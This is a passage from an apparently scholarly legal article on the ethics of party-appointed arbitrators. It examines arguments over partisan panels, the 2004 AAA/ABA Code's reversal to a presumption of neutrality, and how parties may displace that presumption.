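Pashman was right about procedure, but his answer concedes a good deal. Two informed companies can apparently get an enforceable award from a panel with partisan members by keeping quiet after disclosure. To that extent impartiality is a protection for the parties, and they can give it up. Pashman's disagreement with Rau then comes down largely to how they do so. Under the New Jersey rule they decide about a named person whose ties they know, whereas a clause in a contract commits them years before anyone knows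 who will sit. (Pashman left open whether a clause in the contract could waive disclosure in advance.)

His second concern was public faith in arbitration, which the parties cannot waive because it is not theirs. Clifford thought the general public "not in the least bit concerned" about tripartite commercial panels, and expected any loss of confidence to be insignificant next to the value of the practice. A survey could test Clifford's view of the public, but it could not settle the disagreement about values, which is whether informed consent is enough to excuse someone with a judge's power from a judge's duty.

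### Advocacy in the deliberation room

Most of the other claims about partisan arbitrators are empirical, and nearly all the evidence for them is practitioners' testimony. One source is a 1954 article on tripartite boards by Bernard Gold and Helmut Furth, student editors of the *Harvard Law Review* who interviewed practitioners with help from other editors. Byrne supplemented their findings with her own interviews. The three reinsurance lawyers she interviewed, all on the same day in January 2003, were partners in the same New York firm. She cited no study that compared partisan panels with neutral ones.

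The main practical argument for partisan arbitrators is that they make sure the third arbitrator understands each side's case. Lawyers at the hearing have to guess what is troubling him, but in private he may tell the party-appointed arbitrators which way he is leaning and why, and they can then respond to his doubts. Gold and Furth thought an appointee could keep the panel from overlooking the strong points of a party's case. One of Byrne's lawyers added that the third arbitrator often gives more respect to a fellow arbitrator's questions to a witness than to the same questions from a lawyer.

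That lawyer told her about an appointee who disliked acting as a partisan. The man knew the industry, quickly saw the weaknesses in the case and asked questions that drew out damaging answers. The lawyer thought a shrewder partisan would have avoided this. The answers hurt his client but gave the panel true information it might otherwise have missed, so the story supports partisan arbitrators only from the point of view of a party with something to hide.

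A neutral appointee who knows the trade can also explain technical points, and Byrne suggested that an all-neutral panel might keep most of the advantages of a partisan one. Critics have a stronger case against letting a partisan press an argument she finds weak. The labor arbitrator Harold Davey, in *The Uses and Misuses of Tripartite Boards in Grievance Arbitration*, complained that the closed session gives a party a second chance. He thought a party that could not make its case in open hearing before a competent arbitrator should have settled or dropped the matter. Davey admitted that he did not have an open mind on the subject. He was also writing about grievances under union contracts, where the usual alternative was a single arbitrator, not a panel of three neutrals.

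His objection also applies to commercial cases in one respect. The parties' lawyers are absent from the arbitrators' deliberations, so when a partisan arbitrator makes a new argument there, only the other party-appointed arbitrator can answer it. A party can therefore lose because it picked the less able advocate.

### Acceptance and compromise

Defenders also claim that losers accept an award more readily if they appointed someone to the panel. The stakes in reinsurance are high and appeals nearly impossible, and Byrne's lawyers described clients as uneasy about leaving everything to one person. They thought a client could accept even a unanimous loss if it trusted that its appointee had made every argument. Gold and Furth reported that an appointee made the result more acceptable even when he dissented.

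This is plausible, but the available figures do not test it. Byrne repeated an estimate that parties challenge fewer than one percent of private-sector labor awards in court, but did not break it down by type of panel. Park cites a survey by an affiliate of the American Arbitration Association that asked parties and lawyers in international arbitrations to rank eight features of the process. A "fair and just result" came first among both claimants (75 percent) and respondents (90 percent), ahead of cost, speed and finality. That ranking does not show whether they would favor partisan arbitrators, because a company that wants a fair result might be reassured by its own partisan or alarmed by its opponent's.

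Gold and Furth described two ways partisan arbitrators could produce a compromise figure. The third arbitrator may look for an outcome both sides can tolerate, or the arguments on each side may change the view he would have reached alone. Both seem likely, but whether they are improvements depends on the dispute. Ted Kheel, a well-known labor arbitrator whom Byrne interviewed, thought partisans were useful when a union and an employer were arguing over pay under a new contract, since the answer is a bargain anyway. He preferred a single arbitrator when the question was what an existing contract required. Even Davey accepted tripartite boards for disputes over future terms.

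Most commercial arbitrations are about existing contracts. If a supplier delivered what it promised, making it refund half the price is a mistake, even if both sides are content with it. The case for compromise is stronger once the panel has found a breach and has to set the damages.

If arbitration is, as Rau views it, a way of reaching the result that the parties would have reached by settling, it ought to reflect their relative bargaining strength, and their choice of arbitrators would reflect it too. A company that thinks of an award as a settlement may find nothing wrong with this. On the adjudication view it is a serious objection, because a weak party with a good claim goes to a tribunal to escape its opponent's bargaining power. More data on compromise would not resolve this, since the two views differ on what counts as a good outcome.

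One of the lawyers also argued that non-neutral arbitrators can help cases settle. He said that such an arbitrator can talk to the party that appointed her after deliberating with her colleagues, and that a party concedes more willingly when its own appointee explains the weaknesses in its case than when the chair does. She can honestly give the party her own opinion of its case, but if the useful information is what the chair said in private, the advantage depends on breaking the secrecy of the deliberations.

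### Overreaching, delay and the third arbitrator's vote

Defenders of the system say partisanship is self-limiting because a partisan arbitrator needs the vote of the third arbitrator, who stops listening to anyone who ignores the evidence. The reinsurance lawyers thought this worked well in their small industry, where the same people meet repeatedly. Gold and Furth likewise noted that a third arbitrator might break off consultations with a party appointee who was too partial.

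According to Byrne, writers on international arbitration argue against appointing advocates as arbitrators at all, because they expect the chair to notice the advocate at once and favor the side whose arbitrator is less zealous. A company that believes this has reason to appoint someone fair-minded even when the rules allow a partisan.

The check is also limited. It deters clumsy partisanship, but a partisan who stays courteous and doesn't mention a document that hurts her side may never lose the chair's trust. It depends on the appointee being free to change her mind. In labor arbitration, parties expect their appointee to vote for them even when the case has no merit, and one practitioner told Byrne that a union's appointee might never be forgiven for siding with management. When the third arbitrator knows in advance how both colleagues must vote, he learns little from their arguments.

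The complaints about delay come from people who have chaired or helped run such panels. They describe partisan arbitrators who arrive late, drag out the choice of the third arbitrator, or threaten to resign unless they get the award they want. Gold and Furth also found appointees who withdrew to put pressure on the others. All of these tactics already violated the 1977 Code, and nobody seems to have counted how often they occur. Some of the delay would remain with three neutrals, because three busy people would still have to coordinate their schedules. Parties have reason to fight over the third arbitrator if the other two votes are predictable, since the third vote then decides the case. One of the reinsurance lawyers said that his client blamed a defeat partly on the opponent getting its own candidate appointed as chair.

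Finally, critics complain that because the party-appointed arbitrators vote predictably, only the third arbitrator really decides the case, and the parties pay for two extra people. The reinsurance lawyers partly agreed. They told Byrne that if both appointees lose the third arbitrator's respect, that arbitrator in effect decides the case alone, which their clients were trying to avoid.

Employers and unions had long experience of partisan boards, and many of them gave the boards up. Davey reported federal figures on large labor contracts, most of them covering ad hoc arbitration, in which the parties pick arbitrators afresh for each dispute. Between 1952 and 1961–62, the share of contracts providing for a tripartite board fell from 51 to 42 percent, while the share providing for a single arbitrator rose from 42 to 53 percent. In a sample of 500 awards that the American Arbitration Association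 handled in 1967, 6 percent of the contracts called for a board, and the parties waived it in about a quarter of those cases. These figures are better evidence than interviews because they record what parties did, but they don't show whether parties avoided boards because they disliked partisan arbitrators or because a single arbitrator is cheaper. Arnold Zack also looked at the labor experience in *Tripartite interest and grievance arbitration. 1. Tripartite panels* and was not persuaded that tripartite panels decided any better than a single arbitrator.

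### The CPR commission and screened selection

The strongest institutional opponent of partisan arbitrators was the CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution, which publishes its own arbitration rules. Its commission of more than fifty arbitration experts reached a consensus that every panel member should behave as a neutral. Thomas Stipanowich and Peter Kaskell published the commission's views in a 2001 book, which Byrne summarized. The commissioners thought the partisan system was ethically inappropriate and harmed the reputation of arbitration and the credibility of the arbitrators who took part. One commissioner who had chaired such panels swore never to do so again, because he had to conduct two arbitrations, first the hearing and then the argument among the arbitrators.

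The consensus of fifty expert commissioners is better evidence than the views of three partners in one firm, but it is still testimony, and the commissioners were judging the system by their own standards of good practice. It is good evidence that respected arbitrators found partisan panels unpleasant and hard to manage, but weaker evidence of what the companies that used those panels wanted.

CPR's rules require every arbitrator to be independent and impartial, however appointed. They also offer "screened selection," in which each side chooses an arbitrator who does not know which side chose them or who is paying their fees. According to the law-firm website International Arbitration Attorney, the candidates generally come from CPR's own panel of neutrals, although parties may propose others, and CPR's list discloses anything that might raise justifiable doubt about a candidate's independence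 or impartiality.

Screening keeps an arbitrator from knowing who appointed her, so she cannot return the favor or try to earn another appointment from the same party. But that party may still have chosen her for opinions that favor its side. Some arbitrators could probably guess who appointed them, such as a former insurance executive in a dispute between an insurer and a factory owner. Screening also prevents parties from interviewing a candidate or discussing strategy with their appointee, since either conversation would reveal who appointed her.

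Stipanowich and Kaskell went further than the rules, advising parties in domestic cases to avoid party-appointed arbitrators, neutral or not, unless the parties adopted safeguards against the abuses of tripartite panels. They made an exception for international cases, where an appointee can explain one side's legal and cultural background to arbitrators who do not share it.

### Whether open partisanship is more honest

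Justice Clifford thought that recognizing the partisanship of party-appointed arbitrators was "the only intellectually honest approach to the situation." Rau quoted him with approval, and Byrne reported the reasoning behind this view. A party picks someone it expects to be sympathetic. Even in international arbitration, where the rules demand independence, it may appoint a person who shares its nationality, economic philosophy or legal culture. Experts appointed for their experience bring the assumptions of their trade. On this view, the appointee will lean toward the appointing party anyway, so it is better for everyone to know it.

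A practical argument for openly partisan appointees is that if the rules call an appointee neutral and she is secretly partisan, the third arbitrator will trust her more than he should. Clifford himself wrote that it would be evil for an arbitrator to be partial when the parties expected neutrality.

Park replied that few people are free of all predispositions, but that some are more detached than others about a given dispute and that arbitrators can be willing to listen carefully to both sides. In a book, Park, Laurence Craig and Jan Paulsson described independence as an attitude that keeps an arbitrator from "compromising his convictions and his reputation" merely to satisfy the party that named him.

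A shipowner might appoint a retired captain as arbitrator in a dispute over cargo lost in a storm. Her background may lead her to believe another captain's account more readily than a banker would, and she may be right to. But if she concludes that the other captain was careless and still votes for the shipowner, she has set aside her own judgment to please the party that appointed her. Clifford's argument shows that sympathy arising from an arbitrator's background is almost unavoidable, but voting against her own judgment is a choice that rules can forbid.

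This reply does not fully separate neutral arbitrators from partisan ones, because on the most natural reading of the Code a partisan may not vote against her own conclusion either. Byrne likewise thought the standard that Craig, Park and Paulsson described was consistent with what had always been expected of non-neutral arbitrators under American ethics rules. The two roles differ mainly in what the captain may do before she reaches a conclusion. As a neutral, she has to try to correct for her sympathy with other captains and keep her distance from the shipowner, whereas a non-neutral may indulge that sympathy and discuss the case with the shipowner's lawyers.

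Much therefore depends on whether telling an appointee to be neutral makes her favor the appointing party less. Neither Clifford nor his critics had evidence on this, and the experiments on appointee bias came later. If the instruction does little, a rule of neutrality mostly helps covert partisans, because their fellow arbitrators will believe they are neutral. The rule is worth having if the instruction works even moderately well, although no arbitrator is completely neutral. Although Clifford did not draw this conclusion, his premise that every appointee favors the appointing party could also support Stipanowich and Kaskell's view that, at least in domestic cases, neither side should appoint an arbitrator on its own.

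## How the presumption was reversed between 1995 and 2004

The review of the 1977 Code began over advertising and reached party-appointed arbitrators only about four years later. By Byrne's account, the AAA asked Robert Holtzman, a Los Angeles lawyer and arbitrator, to give lectures on arbitration that it could use for promotion. While preparing, he noticed that Canon I seemed to forbid such promotion. Under the canon, soliciting an appointment was inconsistent with the integrity of arbitration, although a person could "indicate a general willingness to serve." By the 1990s arbitrators and arbitral institutions were advertising openly.

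In 1995 the ABA convened a committee to update the Code. Its members came from the ABA's Section of Dispute Resolution and Ethics Committee, and from the AAA and CPR. They worked until 1999, mostly on advertising and disclosure. Disclosure practice had become much more sophisticated since 1977, and the old text was particularly weak on conversations before an appointment. The committee did not change the presumption about party-appointed arbitrators. It expected easy approval from the House of Delegates, the ABA's policymaking body.

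Most of this early history comes from an interview that Robert Holtzman gave Byrne in October 2002, while he was still working on the revision. In his own article seven years later, Holtzman instead attributed the end of the advertising ban to First Amendment challenges to similar restrictions in other professions. The explanations are compatible, since the lectures explain how he noticed the problem and the court challenges explain why the ban was hard to keep. Neither explanation concerns neutrality. If the rest of the ABA had accepted the 1999 draft, party-appointed arbitrators would presumably have remained partisan by default.

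### The international lawyers' objection

Several ABA sections reviewed the draft, and the Section of International Law and Practice sent it back with heavy criticism. The criticism concerned party-appointed arbitrators, which surprised the drafters. The 1977 Code had rules for the neutral third arbitrator and for partisan arbitrators, but no guidance for party-appointed arbitrators who were supposed to be neutral. Nearly every party-appointed arbitrator in international arbitration is in that position.

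Suppose a French buyer and an American seller agreed in 1990 that all three of their arbitrators would be neutral. The buyer's appointee had to help choose the third arbitrator and wanted to know what the buyer thought of the candidates. Canon VII expressly allowed a non-neutral arbitrator to ask, but no provision gave a neutral appointee the same permission, and Canon III generally barred arbitrators from discussing a case privately with one party. The appointee could reasonably have wondered whether she was allowed to ask the buyer.

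The international lawyers wanted the drafters to align the Code with the rules used abroad. The International Bar Association had issued ethics rules for international arbitrators in 1987 that made impartiality and independence the two tests of bias. Under those rules, an arbitrator is partial if he favors a party or is prejudiced about the subject of the dispute, and dependent if he has a relationship with a party or with someone closely connected to one. Facts also create an appearance of bias if they would lead a reasonable person who didn't know the arbitrator's true state of mind to think him dependent, and the best remedy for that appearance is full disclosure.

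The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers arbitrations from Paris, required every arbitrator to be independent of the parties and to remain so. A candidate had to disclose any past or present relationship with the parties or their lawyers to the ICC's Secretary General. If he disclosed nothing, or nobody objected to what he disclosed, the Secretary General could confirm him. Otherwise the nomination went to the ICC's Court of Arbitration, which supervises cases but does not decide them. The ICC would probably not have confirmed Dr. Baehr, whom New York's highest court allowed to sit as an insurer's arbitrator even though he was a director and paid consultant of the company.

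The AAA's own international rules similarly stated that arbitrators "shall be impartial and independent." The AAA therefore required neutrality from party appointees in its international cases while co-sponsoring a Code that presumed they were not neutral.

These international standards were strict, but parties could agree to relax them. Agreements to do without independence were very rare in ICC cases, and the Court of Arbitration might still refuse to confirm the nominee. American practice also let the parties choose. The two systems differed most in their presumption when a contract didn't mention neutrality.

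### Cross-border disputes under two standards

The 1977 Code made some allowance for foreign practice. Canon VII warned that the law might require three neutral arbitrators when a case took place outside the United States. But by the 1990s, the location of a case was a poor guide to whether the dispute was international.

For example, a Brazilian mining company might buy pumps from an Ohio manufacturer under a contract that provides for arbitration in Cleveland, with each side choosing one arbitrator. The Brazilian company, used to international practice, appoints an independent engineer and avoids private contact with him. The manufacturer appoints a friendly former executive, who announces that he will speak to it privately and does so throughout the case. Both companies have behaved properly by the standards they know, but only the manufacturer has an ally on the panel.

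An Ohio federal court dealt with a similar mismatch in 1981, in *Fertilizer Corp. of India v. IDI Management*. Each side had appointed an arbitrator under the ICC's rules. The Indian company's appointee had been its lawyer in at least two earlier cases, and nobody had told IDI. When the Indian company asked the court to enforce its award, IDI objected that American public policy forbade even the appearance of bias in an arbitrator. (Under the main treaty on foreign awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award that would violate its own country's public policy.)

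The court rejected IDI's objection. It distinguished *Commonwealth Coatings*, which had concerned a third arbitrator, and held that an appearance of bias was not enough. The judge also remarked that it was still unclear whether an "independent" arbitrator had to be neutral. IDI asked him to reconsider, arguing that independence and disclosure were fundamental to the ICC's rules, but he kept to his decision, particularly because the award had been unanimous.

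The case shows why international lawyers found the American position confusing. The parties had chosen rules that required independence, yet the court treated the arbitrator's ties more leniently because one side had appointed him. The case lends less support to the fear that partisan arbitrators would make awards unenforceable, because the objection to the arbitrator failed. A foreign court might have been stricter, but Byrne cited no case in which one had refused to enforce an award because of a partisan American arbitrator.

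### The Task Force and its drafts

Carol Emory, who chaired the Section of Dispute Resolution, responded to the criticism by forming an Ethics Task Force to reconsider the role of party-appointed arbitrators from the beginning. Of its seven ABA members, Emory and Robert Holtzman came from her section, and the others came from the groups for business law, litigation, senior lawyers, international law, and torts and insurance. Partisan arbitrators were common in insurance. Florence Peterson, the AAA's general counsel, also helped prepare the 2002 draft, as did Thomas Stipanowich, the president of CPR, a leading critic of partisan arbitrators and co-author of the book that condemned partisan panels.

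The Task Force produced a working draft in 2001 under a new title, *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Domestic and International Commercial Disputes*. It wanted one code for domestic and international cases because many disputes were no longer clearly one or the other. *Arbitrator Code of Ethics Revamped*, a notice announcing the working draft, described it as a joint effort by the ABA and the AAA that had taken four years. Further drafts followed in 2002 and 2003. Peterson urged the revisers to defer to the original document wherever they could, because of its standing with judges.

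Howard Holtzmann, who had chaired the 1977 committee, had doubts about the new presumption. He told Byrne in March 2003 that parties might learn of it only at their first meeting with the arbitrators, which would delay the case. He was more worried about cases not administered by any institution. Two companies might use partisan arbitrators as they always had, without discussing neutrality, and the loser might then challenge the award over what their silence had meant. He expected more litigation and uncertainty whichever way a court ruled. He wanted the sponsors to educate everyone the Code covered. Otherwise, he thought it might be better to apply the revision only to AAA arbitrators for the time being. The sponsors kept the wider coverage.

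The executive committee of the AAA's board approved the revision in September 2003, but the wording changed before adoption. The AAA also changed its commercial rules in the same direction that year. The draft Byrne quoted that autumn included an instruction to guard against prejudice based on a party's "personal characteristics, background or performance at the arbitration", a phrase missing from Canon I as adopted. The final version also returned to the 1977 title, without the words "Domestic and International."

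The House of Delegates approved the Code on February 9, 2004, at its San Antonio meeting, which Rodgers (2004) covered in *Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*. The Code took effect on March 1. Bruce Meyerson and John Townsend, who took part in the final negotiations for the ABA and the AAA respectively, later wrote in *2004 Code of Ethics for Commercial Arbitrators Explained* that the sponsors called it a revision to signal continuity with the many unchanged provisions and respect for the acceptance that the 1977 Code had won from judges.

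### Which causes mattered most

The article *Both the AAA and the ABA House of Delegates Have Approved* is the closest published record of what the sponsors told the delegates, because it was adapted from the report that recommended the revision to them. The article gave three reasons for reviewing the Code: changes in arbitration law (a revised model act for the states was published in 2000), the globalization of business, and changes in what the public thought of and expected from arbitration. In *Revised Ethics for Arbitrators*, Little (2004), a Denver delegate, attributed the last two reasons to the revision's proponents and described the treatment of party-appointed arbitrators as its most significant change. CCBJ's *AAA/ABA Revised Code Of Ethics Provides Important Guidance On Arbitrators' Conduct* mentioned legal developments and international commerce but not public opinion.

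These were reasons for revising the Code as a whole. The American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association explained the change for party-appointed arbitrators in the 2004 Code's Note on Neutrality. They wrote that neutrality "generally is essential" when the parties, the nature of the dispute or the enforcement of the award may have international aspects. They gave no other specific reason for preferring neutral appointees.

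The order of events also suggests that international practice was the main cause. A committee worked for four years without changing the presumption. The international lawyers then objected, and the ABA created a new body to address the issue they had raised.

That cause does not fully explain the rule the Task Force chose, because the Task Force could have presumed neutrality only in international cases. Two Connecticut insurers arbitrating in Hartford over a Connecticut policy do not need the ICC's standards. But international cases are hard to separate from domestic ones. An Ohio company may have a Japanese owner, and the winner of a wholly American dispute may have to collect from a bank account in London. When the parties sign the contract, they often cannot know whether either fact will matter. A single presumption avoided arguments over which cases were international, but it also changed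 the rule for purely domestic cases.

The gap in the guidance for neutral appointees was a defect that called for new rules, but the 2004 Code could have added them without reversing the presumption. Most of the rules that fill the gap are in Canon III, which now lets any party-appointed arbitrator consult the appointing party about the choice of the third arbitrator, her own fee, and whether she is supposed to be neutral. A candidate may also answer a party's questions about her suitability and availability, as long as they do not discuss the merits of the case. These rules would have been just as useful under the old presumption, so the gap does not explain why the Code now presumes every party-appointed arbitrator to be neutral.

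The importance of public confidence is harder to judge. Peterson told Byrne in September 2002 that the revisers expected the new presumption to promote uniformity and integrity. Feerick (2001), in *1977 Code of Ethics for Arbitrators*, had also argued that arbitration needed closer ethical scrutiny because it is private and courts can do little to review it. Feerick was dean of Fordham's law school and advised Byrne on her article, so their accounts are not entirely independent.

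Arbitration had a public image problem at the time, but the complaint was that people had been forced into it, often against a company that used the same arbitrators repeatedly. Menkel-Meadow (2002), in *Ethics Issues in Arbitration and Related Dispute Resolution Processes*, described an outcry over companies that put arbitration clauses in contracts with consumers, employees and patients, many of whom had not read or understood them. She also questioned whether the field should regulate itself, comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. Newspapers had been running articles about the clauses since at least 1997. Removing partisans from panels in disputes between businesses would do almost nothing for an employee who had unknowingly given up the right to sue.

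Robert Holtzman put more emphasis on public image in his later article for a symposium on dissatisfaction with arbitration. He presented the ethics codes as the profession's answer to its critics and called the new treatment of party-appointed arbitrators the 2004 Code's "most radical departure." He did not mention the international lawyers' objection, which he had described to Byrne in 2002. His 2002 account is better evidence of what caused the change, because he gave it closer to the events and identified who raised the issue and when.

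Criticism of partisan arbitrators' conduct probably mattered less than its volume suggests. CPR had representatives on the 1995–1999 committee, yet it kept the presumption. In 2004 the sponsors also repeated their 1977 statement that few cases of unethical behavior by commercial arbitrators had arisen. They could hardly have written that if they saw the reversal as a response to widespread misconduct.

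The courts were not forcing the change either. Michael Hoellering, a former general counsel of the AAA, argued in 1993 that federal judges were becoming less tolerant of partisanship, citing the Connecticut dispute over Daniel McNamara's undisclosed conversations. Ten years later, Byrne thought judges would continue to uphold the right to appoint partisans. Judge Easterbrook's 2002 opinion, issued while the Task Force was at work, supports her view.

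The critics had more visible influence on the rules for arbitrators who remain partisan. The 2004 Code requires full disclosure from these arbitrators and bars them from lobbying the third arbitrator alone. Both rules address familiar complaints. Some people outside the Task Force thought it had gone too far. Byrne cited Feerick for the view that the ban on private conversations with the third arbitrator was too strict, since the third arbitrator could tell the other appointee what he had heard.

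### An older ideal and a new default

The sponsors had preferred a common standard for all arbitrators since 1977. As Byrne wrote, the first Code did not require party appointees to meet the third arbitrator's standards, but in its preamble the sponsors called it "preferable for parties to agree" that every arbitrator should follow the same ethical standards.

In the 2004 Code, the sponsors state directly that it is preferable for all arbitrators to be neutral, and they define "neutral." Their 1977 statement of preference did not use the word, although they could hardly have meant anything else, since the third arbitrator had to be neutral. The larger difference is that the 2004 Code makes neutrality the default, so companies that want partisan arbitrators must provide for them. Under the 1977 Code, companies that wanted all their arbitrators to be neutral had to agree on it or choose rules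 that provided for it.

Howard Holtzmann's committee had held the same ideal but based the default on the practices that arbitrators and lawyers reported to it. Byrne, who described the committee's survey in detail, mentioned no comparable survey for the revision. The revisers could cite clear international rules and their own experience, but they apparently had no new evidence of what American companies expected when they signed a clause providing for party-appointed arbitrators. A second questionnaire could have shown whether most of those companies still expected partisans, which would have made Holtzmann's fear of confusion reasonable, or whether expectations had already shifted and the new presumption merely reflected them.

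### Why partisan arbitrators remained an option

The Task Force still allowed partisan arbitrators. The sponsors explained in the Note on Neutrality that parties to "certain domestic arbitrations in the United States" may prefer them, and Canon X sets out special rules for them. According to Byrne, the revisers kept these rules because some industries had traditionally used non-neutral arbitrators. Reinsurance was the obvious example, and the partners she interviewed from that field gave detailed reasons for keeping the system.

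The result looks like a bargain between the insurance lawyers and the international lawyers, although Byrne did not report an explicit one. The international lawyers got a presumption that matched practice abroad, and domestic industries could keep partisan arbitrators if they asked for them. Neither side had to give up much, since international rules already allowed parties to agree otherwise and reinsurers arbitrate often enough to learn what to put in their contracts. Feerick had asked for a similar balance between closer scrutiny of arbitrators' ethics and great respect for the parties' choice of procedure.

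Keeping a separate canon also made practical sense because the Code cannot override the parties' agreement, and courts were enforcing agreements for partisan panels. If the revisers had deleted the special rules, companies could still have appointed partisans, but those arbitrators would have had no ethical guidance written for them. The third arbitrator and the opposing party would also have lost limits they could cite.

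CPR had wanted every arbitrator to be neutral, but it could accept the compromise because it did not have to use Canon X. According to a note in CPR's copy of the AAA/ABA Code, it adopted the text in 2005 except where it might conflict with CPR's own arbitration rules, which do not allow partisan arbitrators.

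## The presumption of neutrality and how parties can displace it

Canon IX of the 2004 Code sets out when the presumption of neutrality does not apply, and it requires each party-appointed arbitrator to find out which rules apply to her.

### Finding out and reporting

Suppose a winery claims $300,000 from a glass company whose bottles cracked in storage. Their contract provides for a tripartite panel but doesn't mention neutrality. The winery appoints Helen, a packaging engineer, and the glass company appoints Omar, who used to manage a bottling plant.

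Both party-appointed arbitrators begin as neutrals, with the same duties as the third arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association require each of them to find out whether the parties have agreed that their appointees will be neutral or non-neutral. They should do so as early as possible, and no later than the first meeting of the arbitrators and the parties.

Helen starts with the arbitration agreement (including anything the companies agreed orally), the arbitration rules they adopted, and any law on arbitrators' neutrality. If these don't answer the question, she may look for an unstated agreement in the companies' past dealings or in a well-recognized custom of their trade. For example, if they had already arbitrated three disputes with openly partisan appointees, she could infer that they meant to do the same again.

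She then reports her conclusion to both parties and the other arbitrators. If she has concluded that the parties intended partisan arbitrators, she may then act as one unless the parties, the institution administering the case or the panel decides otherwise about her status.

Helen has all the duties of a neutral arbitrator until she reaches that conclusion, and she keeps them if she cannot form a reasonable belief about what the parties intended and nobody else has decided. She should not, for instance, call the winery's lawyer to discuss the cracked bottles while she is still reading the contract. Canon X makes the timing a little less clear, because it requires a non-neutral arbitrator to disclose any earlier private talks by the first meeting, which implies that some will have taken place. A careful appointee would wait to have such talks until she had made her report.

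The rule for doubtful cases makes sense because mistakenly serving as a neutral is easier to repair than mistakenly serving as a partisan. If Helen serves as a neutral for a month and then learns that both companies wanted partisans, the winery has lost a month of private conversation with her. But if she spends that month as a partisan and then learns she should have been neutral, she cannot forget what the winery told her, and the glass company may reasonably want her replaced.

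The Code is not quite consistent about how much doubt requires an appointee to serve as a neutral. In the Note on Neutrality, the sponsors wrote that appointees should do so if "any doubt or uncertainty" exists. Under Canon IX, appointees need only a reasonable belief that the parties wanted partisans. Suppose Helen thinks it fairly likely, though far from certain, that the companies wanted partisans. She has both a reasonable belief and some doubt, so she should serve as a neutral under the Note but may report that she is a partisan under Canon IX. Canon IX probably prevails, since the Note refers to it for resolving the doubt, but an appointee who wants to avoid trouble would follow the Note's stricter wording.

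### Why one side cannot release its own appointee

Under Canon IX, the presumption of neutrality does not apply in types of arbitration where "it is expected by all parties" that the two party-appointed arbitrators may be predisposed. The winery therefore cannot release Helen from her duty to be neutral by telling her it wants her support. Her neutrality protects the glass company, so only the glass company can waive it.

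Even if the winery offers equal treatment by announcing that Omar may take the glass company's side, Helen must still be neutral until the glass company agrees. Helen and Omar cannot settle the matter between themselves either, because their status under the Code depends on what the parties expected. If Helen concludes that the parties wanted partisans and Omar concludes that they wanted neutrals, the disagreement is some evidence that the companies never shared an expectation. Canon IX has no specific rule for that situation, but it would be safest for both to serve as neutrals until the parties, the institution or the panel decides.

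Under the 1977 presumption, a company that wanted a partisan arbitrator could keep one by refusing to agree to anything else. Since 2004, a company that wants neutral appointees has been able to keep them in the same way, because departing from neutrality requires a shared expectation.

The veto matters most after a dispute has begun. When two companies sign a contract, neither knows who will sue whom, and both may be willing to discuss the merits of different kinds of panel. By the time they are in a dispute, each has an idea of how strong its case is and how persuasive its own appointee would be in the arbitrators' private discussions. They are then much less likely to agree on any change, so the presumption usually stands.

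Under Canon IX, either both party-appointed arbitrators are neutral or both are governed by Canon X. The parties' agreement overrides the Code, so the winery and the glass company could in principle agree to have one partisan arbitrator and one neutral. The side with the neutral would probably accept that only if it got something else in return.

### Custom and the appointee's own finding

Canon IX has two weak points. A custom can displace the presumption even if the parties never mentioned neutrality, and the arbitrator makes the initial finding about her own status, even though she would gain the freedom to be partisan if she finds that she is not neutral.

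The rule on custom suits the companies that have the most reason to want partisan arbitrators. Two reinsurers that have used partisan appointees for decades, for example, don't have to rewrite their contracts. The rule also partly addresses Howard Holtzmann's worry about lawsuits over contracts that don't say whether appointees must be neutral.

The old presumption of partisanship probably helped create the customs that can now displace the presumption of neutrality. From 1977 to 2004, a company got partisan appointees under the Code if its contract didn't address neutrality, even if it had never considered the question. After 27 years, an arbitrator could point to this practice as the custom of the trade. Some trades chose partisans deliberately, so their practice is good evidence of what companies want, but in other trades it may only show that nobody changed the default.

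It is also unclear how Canon IX applies to a newcomer to a trade. Suppose a hospital group's new, small reinsurance company signs a standard contract with an established reinsurer without ever having heard of partisan arbitrators. Contract law often holds a company to the well-known customs of a trade it has entered, even if it didn't know them. On that view, the newcomer has implicitly agreed to partisan arbitrators. But Canon IX requires an expectation that all parties share, and this company had none. The sponsors did not say which principle controls. The shared-expectation requirement is the better guide, because under Canon IX a custom counts only as evidence of what these parties agreed. The rule for doubtful cases also favors neutrality once the newcomer objects.

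In 1977, the American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association recognized that some types of arbitration customarily used three neutrals, but they did not list custom among the things that could overcome the presumption of partisanship. An arbitrator could perhaps have treated such a custom as an unwritten part of the contract. Still, going by the wording of the two texts, custom now displaces neutrality more easily than it once displaced partisanship.

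Helen's own interests may also affect her finding about her status. The winery may hope she will be a partisan, and she may want it to appoint her again. The 2004 Code lets her consult the winery privately about her status, but not the glass company. The winery's lawyer may assure her that everyone in the wine business uses partisan appointees. She can write to both companies together to ask what they expected, but Canon IX does not require her to.

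The Code does provide some protection, because Helen has to report her conclusion to everybody and others can overrule it. That is enough if the glass company has an experienced lawyer, who will object at once and ask for evidence of the custom. A company in its first arbitration might take the report as a statement of the rules and not respond. Helen may then proceed as a partisan for the winery, even though the contract was silent on the point and so left her neutral.

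If the companies disagree and no institution is administering the case, the panel may have to decide whether Helen and Omar must be neutral. Canon IX does not bar the two from voting on this, so they can outvote the third arbitrator if both want to be partisans.

A stricter rule could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring an appointee to ask both parties in writing whether they want partisan arbitrators, and to serve as a neutral unless both clearly say yes. The appointee would only have to send two letters. Reinsurers would have to answer a question that seemed pointless to them, but newcomers would learn that arbitrators can be partisan before one began working against them.

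### Three questions about a default rule

Lawyers and economists have studied defaults mainly in contract law, where courts often have to fill gaps that the parties left. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, divided the subject into three questions: whether people may contract out of a rule, what the default should be if they may, and how they may replace it. Both versions of the Code allow parties to choose partisan arbitrators, so the 2004 revision kept the same answer to the first question but changed the default and how parties may replace it.

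On the traditional view, a default should give people the term they would have agreed on themselves. If 90 of every 100 pairs of buyers and sellers want the seller to pay for delivery, making that the default saves those 90 pairs from having to write it down, and the other ten can write something else. Economists call this a majoritarian default.

Applying the majoritarian approach to arbitrators requires a survey of companies' expectations, which the revisers apparently never conducted. The reversal saved most companies trouble if the majority of those that signed contracts in 2004 without addressing neutrality expected neutral arbitrators, but it created work for them if most still expected partisans.

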